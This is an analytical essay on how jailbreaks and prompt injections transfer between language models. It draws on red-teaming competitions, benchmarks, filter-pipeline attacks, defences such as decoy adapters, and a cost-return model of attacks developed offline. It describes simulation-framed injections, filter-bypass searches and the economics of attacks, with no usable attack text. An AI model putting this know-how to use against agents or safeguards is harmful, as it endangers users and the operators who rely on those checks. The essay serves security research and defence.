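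Indirect links can join texts that aren't very similar. If attack A has a similarity of 0.85 to B, and B has 0.85 to C, all three belong to one cluster under the 2026 rule even if A and C score only 0.6. The average similarity within the largest cluster of 2026 was 0.92, so those attacks were close variants, but it was about 0.83 in the next two.

The 2025 paper follows one template with a slot for the harmful task. Sent on its own in a single message, the template made Gemini 1.5 Flash break its rules in 58% of scenarios, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 50%, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 45%, and Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B in 33% each. Nobody had to rewrite it for each scenario, so it was both universal and transferable. However, all five models are now old, and none is from the Claude family, which resisted best in that competition.

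The largest cluster in 2026 contained 63 attacks that told the agent it was inside a simulation and presented the hidden instructions as the simulation's controls. Together they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models. The other four clusters covered three to eight scenarios each.

The 63 attacks in this cluster span nine models and 21 scenarios, but they cover at most a third of the 189 possible combinations, because each attack beat one model in one scenario. The clusters also contain only successes, so this one would look the same whether the simulation template worked on every try or once in every 100.

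Success rates for whole strategies include failed attempts and are less impressive. The organisers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. Attacks that presented the task as a simulation, a game or fiction succeeded 3.7% of the time, against 3.2% for all attempts in the competition. The best strategy, which planted fake reasoning for the agent to continue, reached 4.3%, and most of the others were between 3% and 4%. The average attempt combined four strategies, which blurs the differences between them. Still, knowing the general idea behind an attack seems to give an attacker very little, and the wording and the fit to the scenario seem to matter more.

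Dziemian and colleagues warn that participants' habits also shaped the clusters. Each of the four largest clusters came from a single participant, while the fifth had nine contributors. Someone who keeps reusing a favourite template can produce a broad cluster even if the template works only occasionally. The 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Participants could also see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may inflate the transfer figures, and some may have used similar wording because they knew the same published techniques.

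The paper's abstract attributes the broad clusters to "fundamental weaknesses in instruction following architectures". *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), says only that the attacks potentially exploit weaknesses that models share, which is closer to what the evidence supports. The template succeeded on models from several developers, so the weakness can't be specific to one developer, but the competition didn't test whether it lies in the models' architecture, their training or the agent set-up that all the models shared.

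### From robust models to weak ones

In both competitions, attacks that beat robust models also worked on many others, but attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on robust ones. In the 2026 experiment, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus, where they succeeded 1% to 5% of the time. Of the 276 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, 25% to 64% worked on other weak models, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none on Opus. The organisers have published 95 of these 276 attacks, all of which failed on every closed model tested.

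Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit more basic weaknesses, while attacks on weak models can rely on simple tricks. This is plausible, but the way transfer is calculated can cause some of the difference between the two directions of transfer.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the best data for checking this. The researchers gave agents 18 ordinary tasks, such as looking up the details of a calendar event, on working copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. They planted 35 different persuasive texts for each task, 630 injections in total, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the planted button or link. Every model faced each injection once. Repeating a sample of 120 three times changed the attack success rate by less than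 3%.

They report transfer rates in the strict sense. In the table, the counts for three of the models and all the "any injection" averages are calculated from the published percentages.

| Source model | Successful injections, out of 630 | Average transfer rate to the other five models | Average ASR of those five models on any injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 82.5% | 28% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 70.4% | 27% |
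| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 68.9% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 55.0% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 51.1% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 39.1% | 21% |

Korgul and colleagues conclude that attacks that succeed against more robust models tend to transfer better. The transfer rate does fall steadily from the model with the fewest successful injections to the one with the most, but such a fall is nearly inevitable.

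Take GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The published rates imply that 71 injections worked on both. As a share of GPT-5's 80 successes, that is 88.8%. As a share of DeepSeek's 273, it is 26.0%. The 71 injections are the same in both calculations, and only the denominator changes. In general, if n(A) injections work on model A, n(B) on model B and n(A and B) on both, then

transfer rate from A to B = n(A and B) / n(A)

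transfer rate from B to A = n(A and B) / n(B).

When all models face the same injections, the model in any pair that fails less often will have the higher transfer rate as a source, however similar the two models are. The rate from DeepSeek to GPT-5 could not have been much higher than it was. Even if every injection that beat GPT-5 had also beaten DeepSeek, the rate would have been 80/273, or 29.3%.

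For any pair of models in this benchmark, the transfer rates in the two directions differ only because different numbers of injections succeed on each model. The models also tend to fail on the same injections, which those counts don't explain. If success on GPT-5 were independent of success on DeepSeek, about 35 injections would have worked on both (80 × 273 / 630), but the actual number is twice that.

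Some of this overlap has little to do with the persuasive text. Agents clicked planted buttons far more often than planted links. When the researchers tried the same 35 texts in both forms on one email task, Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked 66% of the buttons and 9% of the links. Buttons accounted for 77 of the 80 successful injections against GPT-5 and 191 of the 273 against DeepSeek. If half of the 630 injections used buttons, the overlap expected by chance between the two models rises from 35 to about 47. The position of the text on the page also matters. On the copy of LinkedIn, text planted in the profile's "About" section worked more than half the time, but the same kind of text in a random post worked 4% of the time or less. Agents built on different models may therefore fail together because some pages are easy to attack regardless of the wording.

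The result for Llama 4 Maverick also counts against robustness as the explanation. Its ASR was only 17%, and the injections that succeeded against it transferred 70.4% of the time, a rate second only to GPT-5's. But Llama completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks without an attack, while GPT-5 completed 89%. Llama probably avoided many injections because it was not capable enough as an agent to reach them. The few that worked may have been the ones it was most likely to encounter.

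Korgul and colleagues suggest that an adversary can develop attacks against the most robust agent and expect them to transfer to weaker ones. Their experiment didn't test this, because it used GPT-5 only to select 80 strong injections from a fixed set of 630. Someone developing attacks against GPT-5 would have written different injections, and whether that effort is worthwhile depends on its cost as well as on how well the attacks transfer.

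Competition participants wrote attacks for particular models, so each source model has its own set of attacks, and the counting method can't explain all the differences in transfer. The fairest comparison uses the same target for every source. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least 44% of the attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded, compared with 1% of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL. The denominators don't affect this large difference.

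The attacks from Opus may still have had advantages besides exploiting deeper weaknesses. Participants beat Opus in only 13 of the 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and every model may well be easy to fool in those scenarios. Comparing attacks from different sources within the same scenario would remove that problem. The people who beat Opus were probably also among the most skilled. They could have perfected their attacks on weaker models first, in which case the attacks "transferred" to models they had already beaten. Finally, with only 44 attacks, a single good template could account for a large part of the result.

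An attacker limited to open-weight models gains the least from these results. The human-written attacks that had worked against Qwen3 VL did no better on the two strictest models than suffixes optimised on the small Qwen3-4B had done on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Skill at writing attacks

By September 2026, the standard published templates no longer worked on most new models, but an automated attacker that wrote its own prompts still did. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small open language model to write prompt injections by rewarding it for successes against OpenAI's models, ending with GPT-5.6-Terra. They then used it, without further training, against six models it had never attacked. The tests came from AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 injection cases covering software projects on GitHub, shopping and daily life.

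The table gives ASRs in per cent. The last column counts a case as broken if any of ten prompts worked.

| Target model | Fixed template | Trained attacker, single prompt | Trained attacker, any of ten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.0 | 71.4 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 3.6 | 49.0 | 87.1 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.0 | 21.4 | 47.3 |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 0.0 | 14.2 | 35.5 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 0.0 | 7.7 | 22.3 |
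| Gemini-3.6-flash | 0.0 | 6.6 | 21.8 |

Before its training, the attacker scored zero on five of the six targets, even with ten prompts per case, and 0.2% on the sixth. It therefore learned the skill in training, on other models. On GPT-5.6-Terra itself, the trained attacker succeeded in 45.0% of cases within ten prompts, slightly fewer than on GPT-6-Luna. It succeeded more often against the Qwen model in the table than against four of the other five targets, even though that model had been trained specifically to resist adaptive prompt injection.

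The study's fixed template is a weak baseline because it is the benchmark's default attack, a generic text that developers have had plenty of time to train against. A better comparison would replay the exact prompts that had worked on GPT-5.6-Terra on the six new targets. Without that, we can't tell from the study how much better fresh prompts transfer than old ones that had already worked on a strong model.

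The attacker also did not adapt to its new targets. It wrote each prompt from the user's task, the surrounding text and the goal of the attack, using the same instructions for every target, so it would have written much the same prompts for Google's model as for OpenAI's. It was skilled at writing new, specific texts that work on a range of models. A human attacker who noticed how each target responds might do better.

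Within ten prompts, the attacker broke 47.3% of cases on GPT-6-Luna. If each prompt had the same independent 21.4% chance of working, it would have broken 91%, so some cases must have been easy and others nearly impossible. Much of this variation depended on the area. Yin and colleagues had trained the attacker only on the GitHub cases. Against GPT-6-Luna, it broke 80% of those within ten prompts, but 47% of the daily-life cases and 15% of the shopping cases. On GLM-5.3-flash, the figures were 44%, 21% and 3%. On the weakest target, DeepSeek-v4-flash, the attacker did equally well in all three areas. Skill seems to carry over to a new model more reliably when the tasks stay the same, at least if the model is fairly strict.

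It also transferred to a different benchmark, though less well. On AgentDojo, which has 629 injection cases in areas such as banking and travel, the attacker succeeded in 29.9% of cases against GPT-5.6-Terra within ten prompts, while the fixed template succeeded in none.

Developers can't count on a new version of a model to undo an attacker's progress. Meta reported that Muse-Spark-1.3 resists prompt injection better than version 1.2. Yin and colleagues gave their attacker extra training against version 1.2, which raised its success rate on that version from 35.5% to 82.3% within ten prompts. The extra training also raised its success rate on version 1.3, which it was not trained against, from 22.0% to 73.9%.

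These results come from one team, and the six targets don't include a Claude model, although Claude models were the hardest to attack in both competitions. But another group found something similar for ordinary jailbreaks. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) presents a program that learns by trial which tactics to combine in a prompt. After learning on a Llama 3 model, its attack success rate on a Mistral model was 31.2%, compared with 36.3% when it didn't have to switch models. A more aggressive version kept 98% of its success rate after switching models. Both versions did better on the new model than WildTeaming, an existing method that combines tactics at random.

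## How the target's safeguards change the transfer rate

Most of the transfer rates so far describe models on their own, or agents in simple test software. A company that sells access to a model in 2026 usually has more safeguards. It trains the model to refuse forbidden requests and monitors accounts for suspicious use. It may also run a classifier (a model that labels text as allowed or forbidden) on each request and another on each answer, and it may replace the model with a new version every few months.

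Suppose the library adds two filters to its assistant. One blocks messages that seem to ask how a novel ends, and the other blocks answers that name a murderer. A reader who developed jailbreaks on his own copy of the underlying model has tested them against neither filter. For prompts that worked on his copy,

transfer rate = P(request passes) × P(model answers, if the request passes) × P(answer passes, if the model answers).

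In an invented example, the prompts pass the request filter 70% of the time, the model answers 60% of those that pass, and the answer filter misses 30% of the answers. The transfer rate is then 12.6%, compared with about 60% without the filters. Most of the drop comes from the answer filter, which is also hard to get around by rewording the request because it checks the model's answer.

Attackers can test prompts against an open-weight model's refusal training before an attack, because the refusal behaviour is stored in the parameters they download. If the target is a closed model, they have to test on a surrogate that may be more lenient, and preference-optimised models have resisted most suffixes developed on lenient ones. Attackers can't download a private filter, but they can build a substitute, which may not make the same mistakes. They also can't test in advance against monitoring or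 a model version that the company hasn't released yet.

Recent refusal training seems to stop most fixed disguises, which obscure a request without reacting to the model's answers. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests, and had three judge models vote on every apparent success. Fixed disguises almost never worked. The strongest attack, a search that adjusts its prompts based on the model's answers, succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of requests. An attacker who cannot query the target can still use fixed disguises, but he can run the search only on a surrogate model and must rely on the resulting prompts transferring to the target.

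### A pipeline of filters

Companies keep their filters private, so McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, built a pipeline to attack, with one classifier before the open model Qwen3-14B and another after it. Their best classifier was a general 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model prompted with instructions and a few worked examples. It outperformed ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety classifier that Google built from the same base model.

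The pipeline was tested on ClearHarm, a set of requests with no plausible innocent use, and an attack counted as successful only if a judge gave the answer the highest score for harm. The filters were set strictly enough to block 15% of harmless requests, which is too many for most real products, so the conditions favoured the defender. Each attack had 40 differently worded tries at every request.

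| Attack | ASR on ClearHarm | Computation (hours on one H100 graphics processor) |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made persuasion attack, not adapted to the filters | 0% | not reported |
| Attack developed on the target pipeline, seeing which layer blocked each try | 71% | 507 |
| Attack on the filters developed on a substitute pipeline, then transferred | 33% | 15 |

The abstract slightly overstates the result when it presents the 33% as evidence that attackers can succeed with no access to the target pipeline. Only the part of the attack aimed at the filters had to transfer, because the persuasion attack against the model needs no adaptation. To save time, the researchers also picked the best candidates by trying them on the target's individual filters. They say an attacker could instead test pairs of candidates on the whole pipeline, but that takes more queries and raises the risk of being caught.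 The 33% is also an ASR on the target, not a transfer rate in the strict sense.

The transfer test was also fairly demanding because the substitute filters ran on Qwen3 with simple instructions, while the target's ran on Gemma 2, another company's model, with more elaborate ones. But both were general chat models following written instructions to classify text. A classifier that a company has trained on its own private data may have less in common with any substitute an attacker can build.

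McKenzie and colleagues also say that their transferred attack would fail against filters that check an answer while the model is still writing it. Their output filter checked only finished answers. Waiting for the whole answer delays every reply, so companies have a reason to check earlier.

Even the 71% attack did worse than the plain persuasion attack did on the same model without filters. Adding material to defeat the filters made the model less likely to give a useful harmful answer, so filters can provide some protection even when an attacker gets past them.

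The 71% attack depended on knowing which layer had blocked a request. According to McKenzie and colleagues, the Claude Opus 4 interface disclosed this, and attackers could infer it for GPT-5 by comparing successive queries. The researchers found weaknesses in both products by attacking one component at a time, but they measured the 71% and 33% rates only on their own pipeline. A company can prevent the 71% attack by making all refusals look alike and take equally long, but the transferred attack needs a different defence.

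To make transfer harder, they advise companies to keep their filters and any closely related models private, and to train the filters on private data or build them from an unpublished model. The problem of the shared base model applies to filters as well as assistants. They don't report how far these measures would lower the 33%. The library probably couldn't follow this advice, since a small organisation is likely to download a public classifier.

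Monitoring is also more likely to catch a search run against the target than a transferred attack. Going by the settings that McKenzie and colleagues report, the search against the first filter alone took more than 300,000 queries to the target, while the transferred attack needed only the 40 versions of each request. An account that sends 40 versions of the same forbidden question might still attract attention, but it would be much easier to miss. Monitoring limits how many times an attacker can try and how long a prompt stays useful, but it does little to reduce the chance that the prompt works the first time somebody sends it.

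### An adapter that separates a derivative from its base

A company that builds on an open-weight model can't hide the original, but it can change its own copy. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) disrupt the search for adversarial suffixes by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to a frozen model. They choose 100 decoy tokens that are rare in normal text and train the adapter to steer searches towards suffixes containing them. Those suffixes should then either fail or be recognisable by the decoys.

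The training combines several penalties. One of them, for each harmful request, is

max(0, L(suffix with a decoy) − L(random suffix) + 0.42),

where L is the loss that suffix searches try to lower. The penalty disappears only when the decoy suffix has a loss at least 0.42 below that of the random one, so an attacker's search sees the decoy as progress. A second penalty works against this by keeping the loss of decoy suffixes from falling far enough to produce a harmful answer.

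Suffixes made on Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B worked on those models, but their ASR dropped to zero on the versions with the adapter. By comparison, *One Leak Away* found that between 36% and 56% of working suffixes still worked after ordinary fine-tuning. The adapter doesn't protect other models, though. When Du and colleagues made suffixes on the adapted Qwen model and tried them on four other open models, the average ASR was 14.5%, compared with 10% for suffixes from the original Qwen.

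The paper counts a harmful answer as a failed attack if the suffix contains a decoy, so its attack success rate (ASR) understates how often attacks draw harmful answers. Across five attacks, Du and colleagues list 124 successful jailbreaks of protected models, 109 of them traceable. If those counts cover all three models and 100 requests each, the attacks drew harmful answers in about 8% of cases, compared with 53% without any defence, and only about 1% of cases were both harmful and untraceable. (The abstract gives "below 0.01%", apparently by mistake, since the results table has 0.01 as a fraction.) Tracing stops the harm only if the company checks for decoys before it replies. Otherwise the attacker still gets the harmful answer, and the company can trace the attack only afterwards.

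This way of counting shouldn't matter much for the zero transfer rate between base and adapted models, because suffixes made on the base models were not traceable. A bigger concern is that the training and test requests both came from JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful requests. The adapter may do less well on requests that weren't in its training data.

Du and colleagues tested attackers who adapt, but only with GCG on Qwen 2.5 7B. In one test, the attacker knew between 20% and 100% of the decoys and avoided them. In another, he knew them all and searched for up to 4,000 steps. The attack success rate was zero every time. However, the test with known decoys used only 25 requests, and in another test of that size GCG succeeded on just four (16%) against the unprotected model. Zero successes in 25 requests is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

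GCG was also a weak choice of attack. On the same unprotected Qwen model, two other suffix attacks reached 89% and 94%, but Du and colleagues didn't test a version of either that used knowledge of the decoys. They acknowledge that the method doesn't cover jailbreaks in ordinary language. The adapter therefore guards against nonsense strings, which already transfer poorly, but not specifically against persona prompts, which transfer best.

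### Minutes or hours

By attacking commercial systems directly, experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The forbidden information these jailbreaks drew out was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide. The time the experts needed varied widely.

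| What differs between the two cases | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Company, both models recent | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Type of request, same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Access to the model | 20 minutes (open-weight) | 5 hours (well-defended closed) |

The claim that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break comes from the last row. Each row compares two unnamed cases, not averages, so these ratios should not be applied to other models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) called time to break "a pretty rough metric". Time to break also depends on the experts, who had been doing this work for two years and had presumably become faster, so the first row may understate how much the safeguards improved.

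Models' scores on GPQA, a measure of capability, accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097). The data come from the 2025 Gray Swan competition, so this is not an independent finding. The Institute attributes improvements in resistance mostly to how much effort companies put into defences, and Davies gave separate classifiers as an example.

The claim that every system was broken is also ten months old. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that its testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol within their budget.

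For an attacker who depends on transfer, how each system was broken matters more than how long it took. The experts broke the first system in ten minutes with a publicly known vulnerability, and the attack succeeded on 98% of requests. The second system, released six months later, took seven hours and required a new, complex attack, which succeeded on 89%. The additional safeguards barely reduced the success rate of the best attack, but they seem to have made the old one useless. Somebody with only a collection of existing prompts would have gone from near-certain success to none, while a skilled attacker would have needed about seven hours to find a new attack.

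### Fixed and adapted attacks in system cards

Developers' system cards and technical reports for new models often give a low ASR for existing attacks sent to the model unchanged. This number is close to a transfer result. It can be useful, but it doesn't measure how well the model would resist an attacker who develops attacks against that model specifically.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes both kinds of test for Beam, an open-weight model. The fixed test planted one message, written as if from the user, in the emails and files that an agent reads. It succeeded in 3.1% of 949 episodes on one benchmark and 3.6% of 560 on another. When the company added a short instruction to ignore commands in retrieved material, the rates fell to 0.3% and 0%. A reader who saw only these last two rates might conclude that prompt injection is nearly solved.

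Reflection AI also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that gets up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts rarely worked, but according to the report, a persistent search could still find a working attack in most scenarios in domains other than biology and chemistry. Those domains included prompt injection, which Gray Swan tested on 85 recorded agent tasks. The prompt injection results may understate the risk, because Gray Swan had trained its injection attacker against Claude models, so some of its skill had to transfer to Beam.

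A third pair of tests shows how much a fixed set of tests can miss. Reflection AI measured how often agents help a malicious user. The fixed version placed each model at a prepared point where the next step would be harmful and recorded whether the model took it. In the adaptive version, another model played the malicious user, starting with a legitimate request and adjusting its approach over up to 15 turns. The figures are percentages of harmful compliance for eight of the 13 models.

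| Model | Fixed situations | Adaptive user |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.0 | 12.8 |
| Beam | 0.0 | 14.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0 | 21.0 |
| Inkling 1T | 0.0 | 37.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 7.3 | 44.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | 47.0 |

Eight of the 13 models scored 0.0% on the fixed situations, but their rates with the adaptive user ranged from 4.4% to 37%. Some of the gap arose because the adaptive conversations were longer, and because a single practical step towards the harmful goal could count against a model even if it refused later.

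The success rate of a fixed attack can also change with the software around the model. On Reflection AI's version of the AgentDyn benchmark, the default injection succeeded against DeepSeek V4 Flash 10% of the time. Yin and colleagues measured 0% for the default attack against what seems to be the same model. Reflection AI warns that its scores aren't comparable with public ones, because it ran every model in its own agent software. So an attacker's injection may fail in one product and work in another that runs on the same model.

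Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also separates an external benchmark from tests with adaptive attackers. VentureBeat reported the results of the adaptive tests. In coding tasks, the attacker failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. A single figure for Opus 4.6 could therefore be 0% or 57%, depending on the task.

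The number of attempts also matters for collections of existing attacks. On Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. As with the trained attacker of Yin and colleagues, repetition helped less than it would have if the attempts were independent, so the success rate over many attempts can't be calculated from the single-attempt rate alone.

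Outside attacks don't always have the lower success rate. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios, but a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. The two figures don't conflict, because Anthropic's browser tests cover its own software, while the benchmark is more general.

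Other companies disclose less. VentureBeat compared the documents for several 2026 models and found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one score for known attacks on its connectors (the links between the model and outside services) and no figures for repeated attempts. Google had published no prompt-injection benchmark for Gemini 3.x.

A low score on known attacks misleads for two reasons. The developer may have trained the model on those attacks or similar ones, so the score may partly measure how well the model learned them. Failed attacks also don't show how close they came to working, so they are weak evidence of what a small change in wording would do. The score is still informative about attackers who reuse prompts from the internet unchanged, but much less so about those who develop new prompts offline. Yin and colleagues showed this with a trained attacker on models where the standard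 template almost never worked.

### How long a working prompt lasts

No published study seems to replay a set of working jailbreaks on each new version of a commercial model. The Institute's comparison of two systems comes closest, but the Institute doesn't say whether the later system succeeded the earlier one or came from a different company. The comparison also covers only one known attack, in one of the most heavily defended domains.

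Benchmark scores for successive versions of a model can give a rough upper limit on how many attacks transfer from one version to the next. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes single-attempt attack success rates on the Gray Swan benchmark of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 5. If both models faced the same attacks, at most about two in five of those that worked on Opus 4.8 can have worked on Opus 5, though rounding makes this figure very approximate. OpenAI's update made much less difference, since attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 20.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol. These similar rates don't show that the same prompts worked on both models, because each could have failed on different attacks.

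An update can also make old prompts work better. Liao and Sun's suffixes succeeded more often on the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 than on the June 2023 version, though the numbers were small.

A replay study would also have to allow for attacks that fail on a second try against an unchanged model, as about half did on the Claude and GPT models in the 2026 Gray Swan competition. At that rate, if a researcher resent 100 previously successful attacks once each, only about 50 would work even without an update. If 40 work after an update, the survival rate is therefore closer to 80% than 40%.

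Companies can shorten the time an attack prompt works without releasing a new model. The UK AI Security Institute mentions safeguards that ban malicious users, and bounty programmes that help developers find attacks already spreading online. Davies described finding attacks, reporting them to OpenAI and Anthropic, and working with the companies on fixes. A secret, rarely used jailbreak probably lasts longer than a published one, though nobody has measured how much longer. This is another advantage of developing attacks offline.

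The developer of an open-weight model can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. A jailbreak that works on the library's assistant today will work just as well next year unless the library adds a filter or updates or replaces the model.

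## The return on an attack developed offline

An attacker who develops a prompt on his own copy of a model pays for the work once and can use the result wherever it succeeds. Software exploits have much the same economics. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give the value of such an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. Prompts need two more terms, because a prompt that works on one model may fail on the next, and because every attempt has its own cost, including the risk of getting caught. The return is then

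return = Σ (tᵢVᵢ − cᵢ) − C,

where C is the cost of development, tᵢ is the chance that the prompt works on target i, Vᵢ is what success there is worth, and cᵢ is the cost of trying. The sum covers only targets worth trying, meaning those where tᵢVᵢ is greater than cᵢ.

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the novelist spends $200 developing a hidden instruction that makes AI agents order her book. She plans to put it in emails to bookshops, each of which uses one of three agents. Some shops will notice the trick and stop dealing with her, and she expects to lose $50 per agent as a result.

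| Agent | Value of success (V) | Chance that it works (t) | tV | Cost of trying (c) | tV − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 | 0.50 | $200 | $50 | $150 |
| B | $1,000 | 0.20 | $200 | $50 | $150 |
| C | $600 | 0.05 | $30 | $50 | −$20 |

The attacker skips the shops that use agent C and makes $150 + $150 − $200 = $100. The instruction works less than half as often on B as on A, but she earns just as much from B because more shops use it.

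### Adding up the targets

To compare source models, it helps to know how much a prompt earns in total relative to what it earns on the source model alone. This ratio is the multiplier:

multiplier = Σ tᵢVᵢ / V(source),

where the sum includes the source. The chance of success on the source is 1, because the attacker keeps only prompts that worked there. If all the models are equally valuable, the multiplier is simply 1 plus the sum of the transfer rates.

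Korgul and colleagues tested planted buttons and links on six models, so each source model has five other targets. The injections that beat GPT-5 had an average transfer rate of 82.5%, and those that beat DeepSeek-R1 had 39.1%:

GPT-5: 1 + 5 × 0.825 = 5.1

DeepSeek-R1: 1 + 5 × 0.391 = 3.0

Injections that work on GPT-5 are harder to find than ones that work on DeepSeek-R1, even though GPT-5 looks like the better source. Of the 630 injections, 80 worked on GPT-5 (one in 7.9) and 273 worked on DeepSeek-R1 (one in 2.3). The table accounts for this by counting, for each source, the total successes on all six models per 100 injections the attacker tries on that source.

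| Source model | Injections that work on it, per 100 tried | Multiplier | Successes on all six models, per 100 tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.7 | 5.1 | 65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.5 | 4.5 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.3 | 4.4 | 90 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.1 | 3.7 | 102 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 3.6 | 108 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.3 | 3.0 | 128 |

The ranking reverses completely when successes are counted per injection tried, with DeepSeek-R1 yielding about twice as many as GPT-5. This is partly because every model faced the same injections, so a source model that is vulnerable to more of them also leaves the attacker with more that work elsewhere. An attacker who skipped the source and sent every injection to all six models would have had 150 successes per 100 injections, more than with any source. Testing on a source model therefore reduces failed attempts on the targets but doesn't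 add successes.

How much that saving is worth depends on c. The counts here leave out successes on the source itself, since an attacker gains little from tricking his own copy. With GPT-5 as the source, trying the 80 working injections on the other five models takes 400 attempts and gives about 330 successes. With DeepSeek-R1, trying the 273 working injections takes 1,365 attempts and gives about 534 successes. DeepSeek-R1 gives 204 more successes for 965 more attempts, so it is the better source if an attempt costs less than about 21% of what a success is worth. An attempt costs almost nothing when injections are sent by mass email, but it may cost more than that 21% for an attacker who loses a paid account after every few failures.

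The answer also changes if the attacker can use only one prompt, as when the novelist's web page has room for a single hidden line. If a try on the source model costs s, one working injection from GPT-5 returns 5.1V − 7.9s, and one from DeepSeek-R1 returns 3.0V − 2.3s. GPT-5 is the better source unless a try costs more than about 39% of V. So the ranking by multiplier still holds after subtracting the cost of finding the attack if the attacker has few places to use it, but reverses if the attacker has few tries.

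In practice, targets are not equally valuable, and one popular target can matter more than the average transfer rate. If GPT-5's users are worth ten times as much to the attacker as those of any other model, the multiplier for DeepSeek-R1 rises from 3.0 to 5.3, even though its injections transfer worse to GPT-5 than to any other target (26%).

Adding up the values across models suits prompt injection, where each agent that follows the injected instructions is another victim. It usually doesn't suit jailbreaks, because someone who wants one forbidden answer gains nothing from getting it again from a second model. An attacker who develops a jailbreak offline already has the source model's answer, so transferring the jailbreak is worth only what a better model would add. Suppose the open model's answer is worth $60 to him and an answer from any of five stronger closed models is worth $100. If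 the jailbreak has an independent 39.1% chance of working on each closed model, there is a 92% chance that at least one will answer. The expected value of his best answer is then $97, which is 1.6 times what he had, not 3.0 times.

### When a better source model pays for itself

An attacker can also spend money to raise t. The distillation experiments suggest one way, which is to train the source model on the target's harmless answers. If this costs ΔC and raises the chance of success from t to t + Δt, it pays when

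ΔC < n × Δt × V,

where n is the number of attempts that pay separately.

Suppose a better source model costs $1,000 and raises t from 2% to 6%. An attacker who makes one attempt recovers that cost on average only if V exceeds $25,000. With 50 attempts, each with its own reward, V only has to exceed $500. A surrogate is a poor purchase for somebody with a single question, but it could suit a group that runs many separate frauds against users of the same product. Δt is uncertain because nobody has measured it for a commercial product with filters.

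### Twenty weak prompts

Instead of improving one prompt, an attacker can collect many. Suppose he has 20 prompts, each with a 5% chance of working on the library's assistant, and needs only one to work. If their chances are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Suppose an attacker has 20 prompts, each with a 5% chance of working on the target model. If the prompts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 64%. If they all exploit the same weakness, they succeed or fail together and the chance is 5%. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, so an attacker who earns money from every success gets the same average return. An attacker who needs only one success does far worse when the prompts fail together. He is also easier to detect because he sends more prompts. If he stops at the first success, he sends about 13 on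 average when the prompts are independent and 19 when they succeed or fail together. If he knew that they fail together, he would stop after the first failure.

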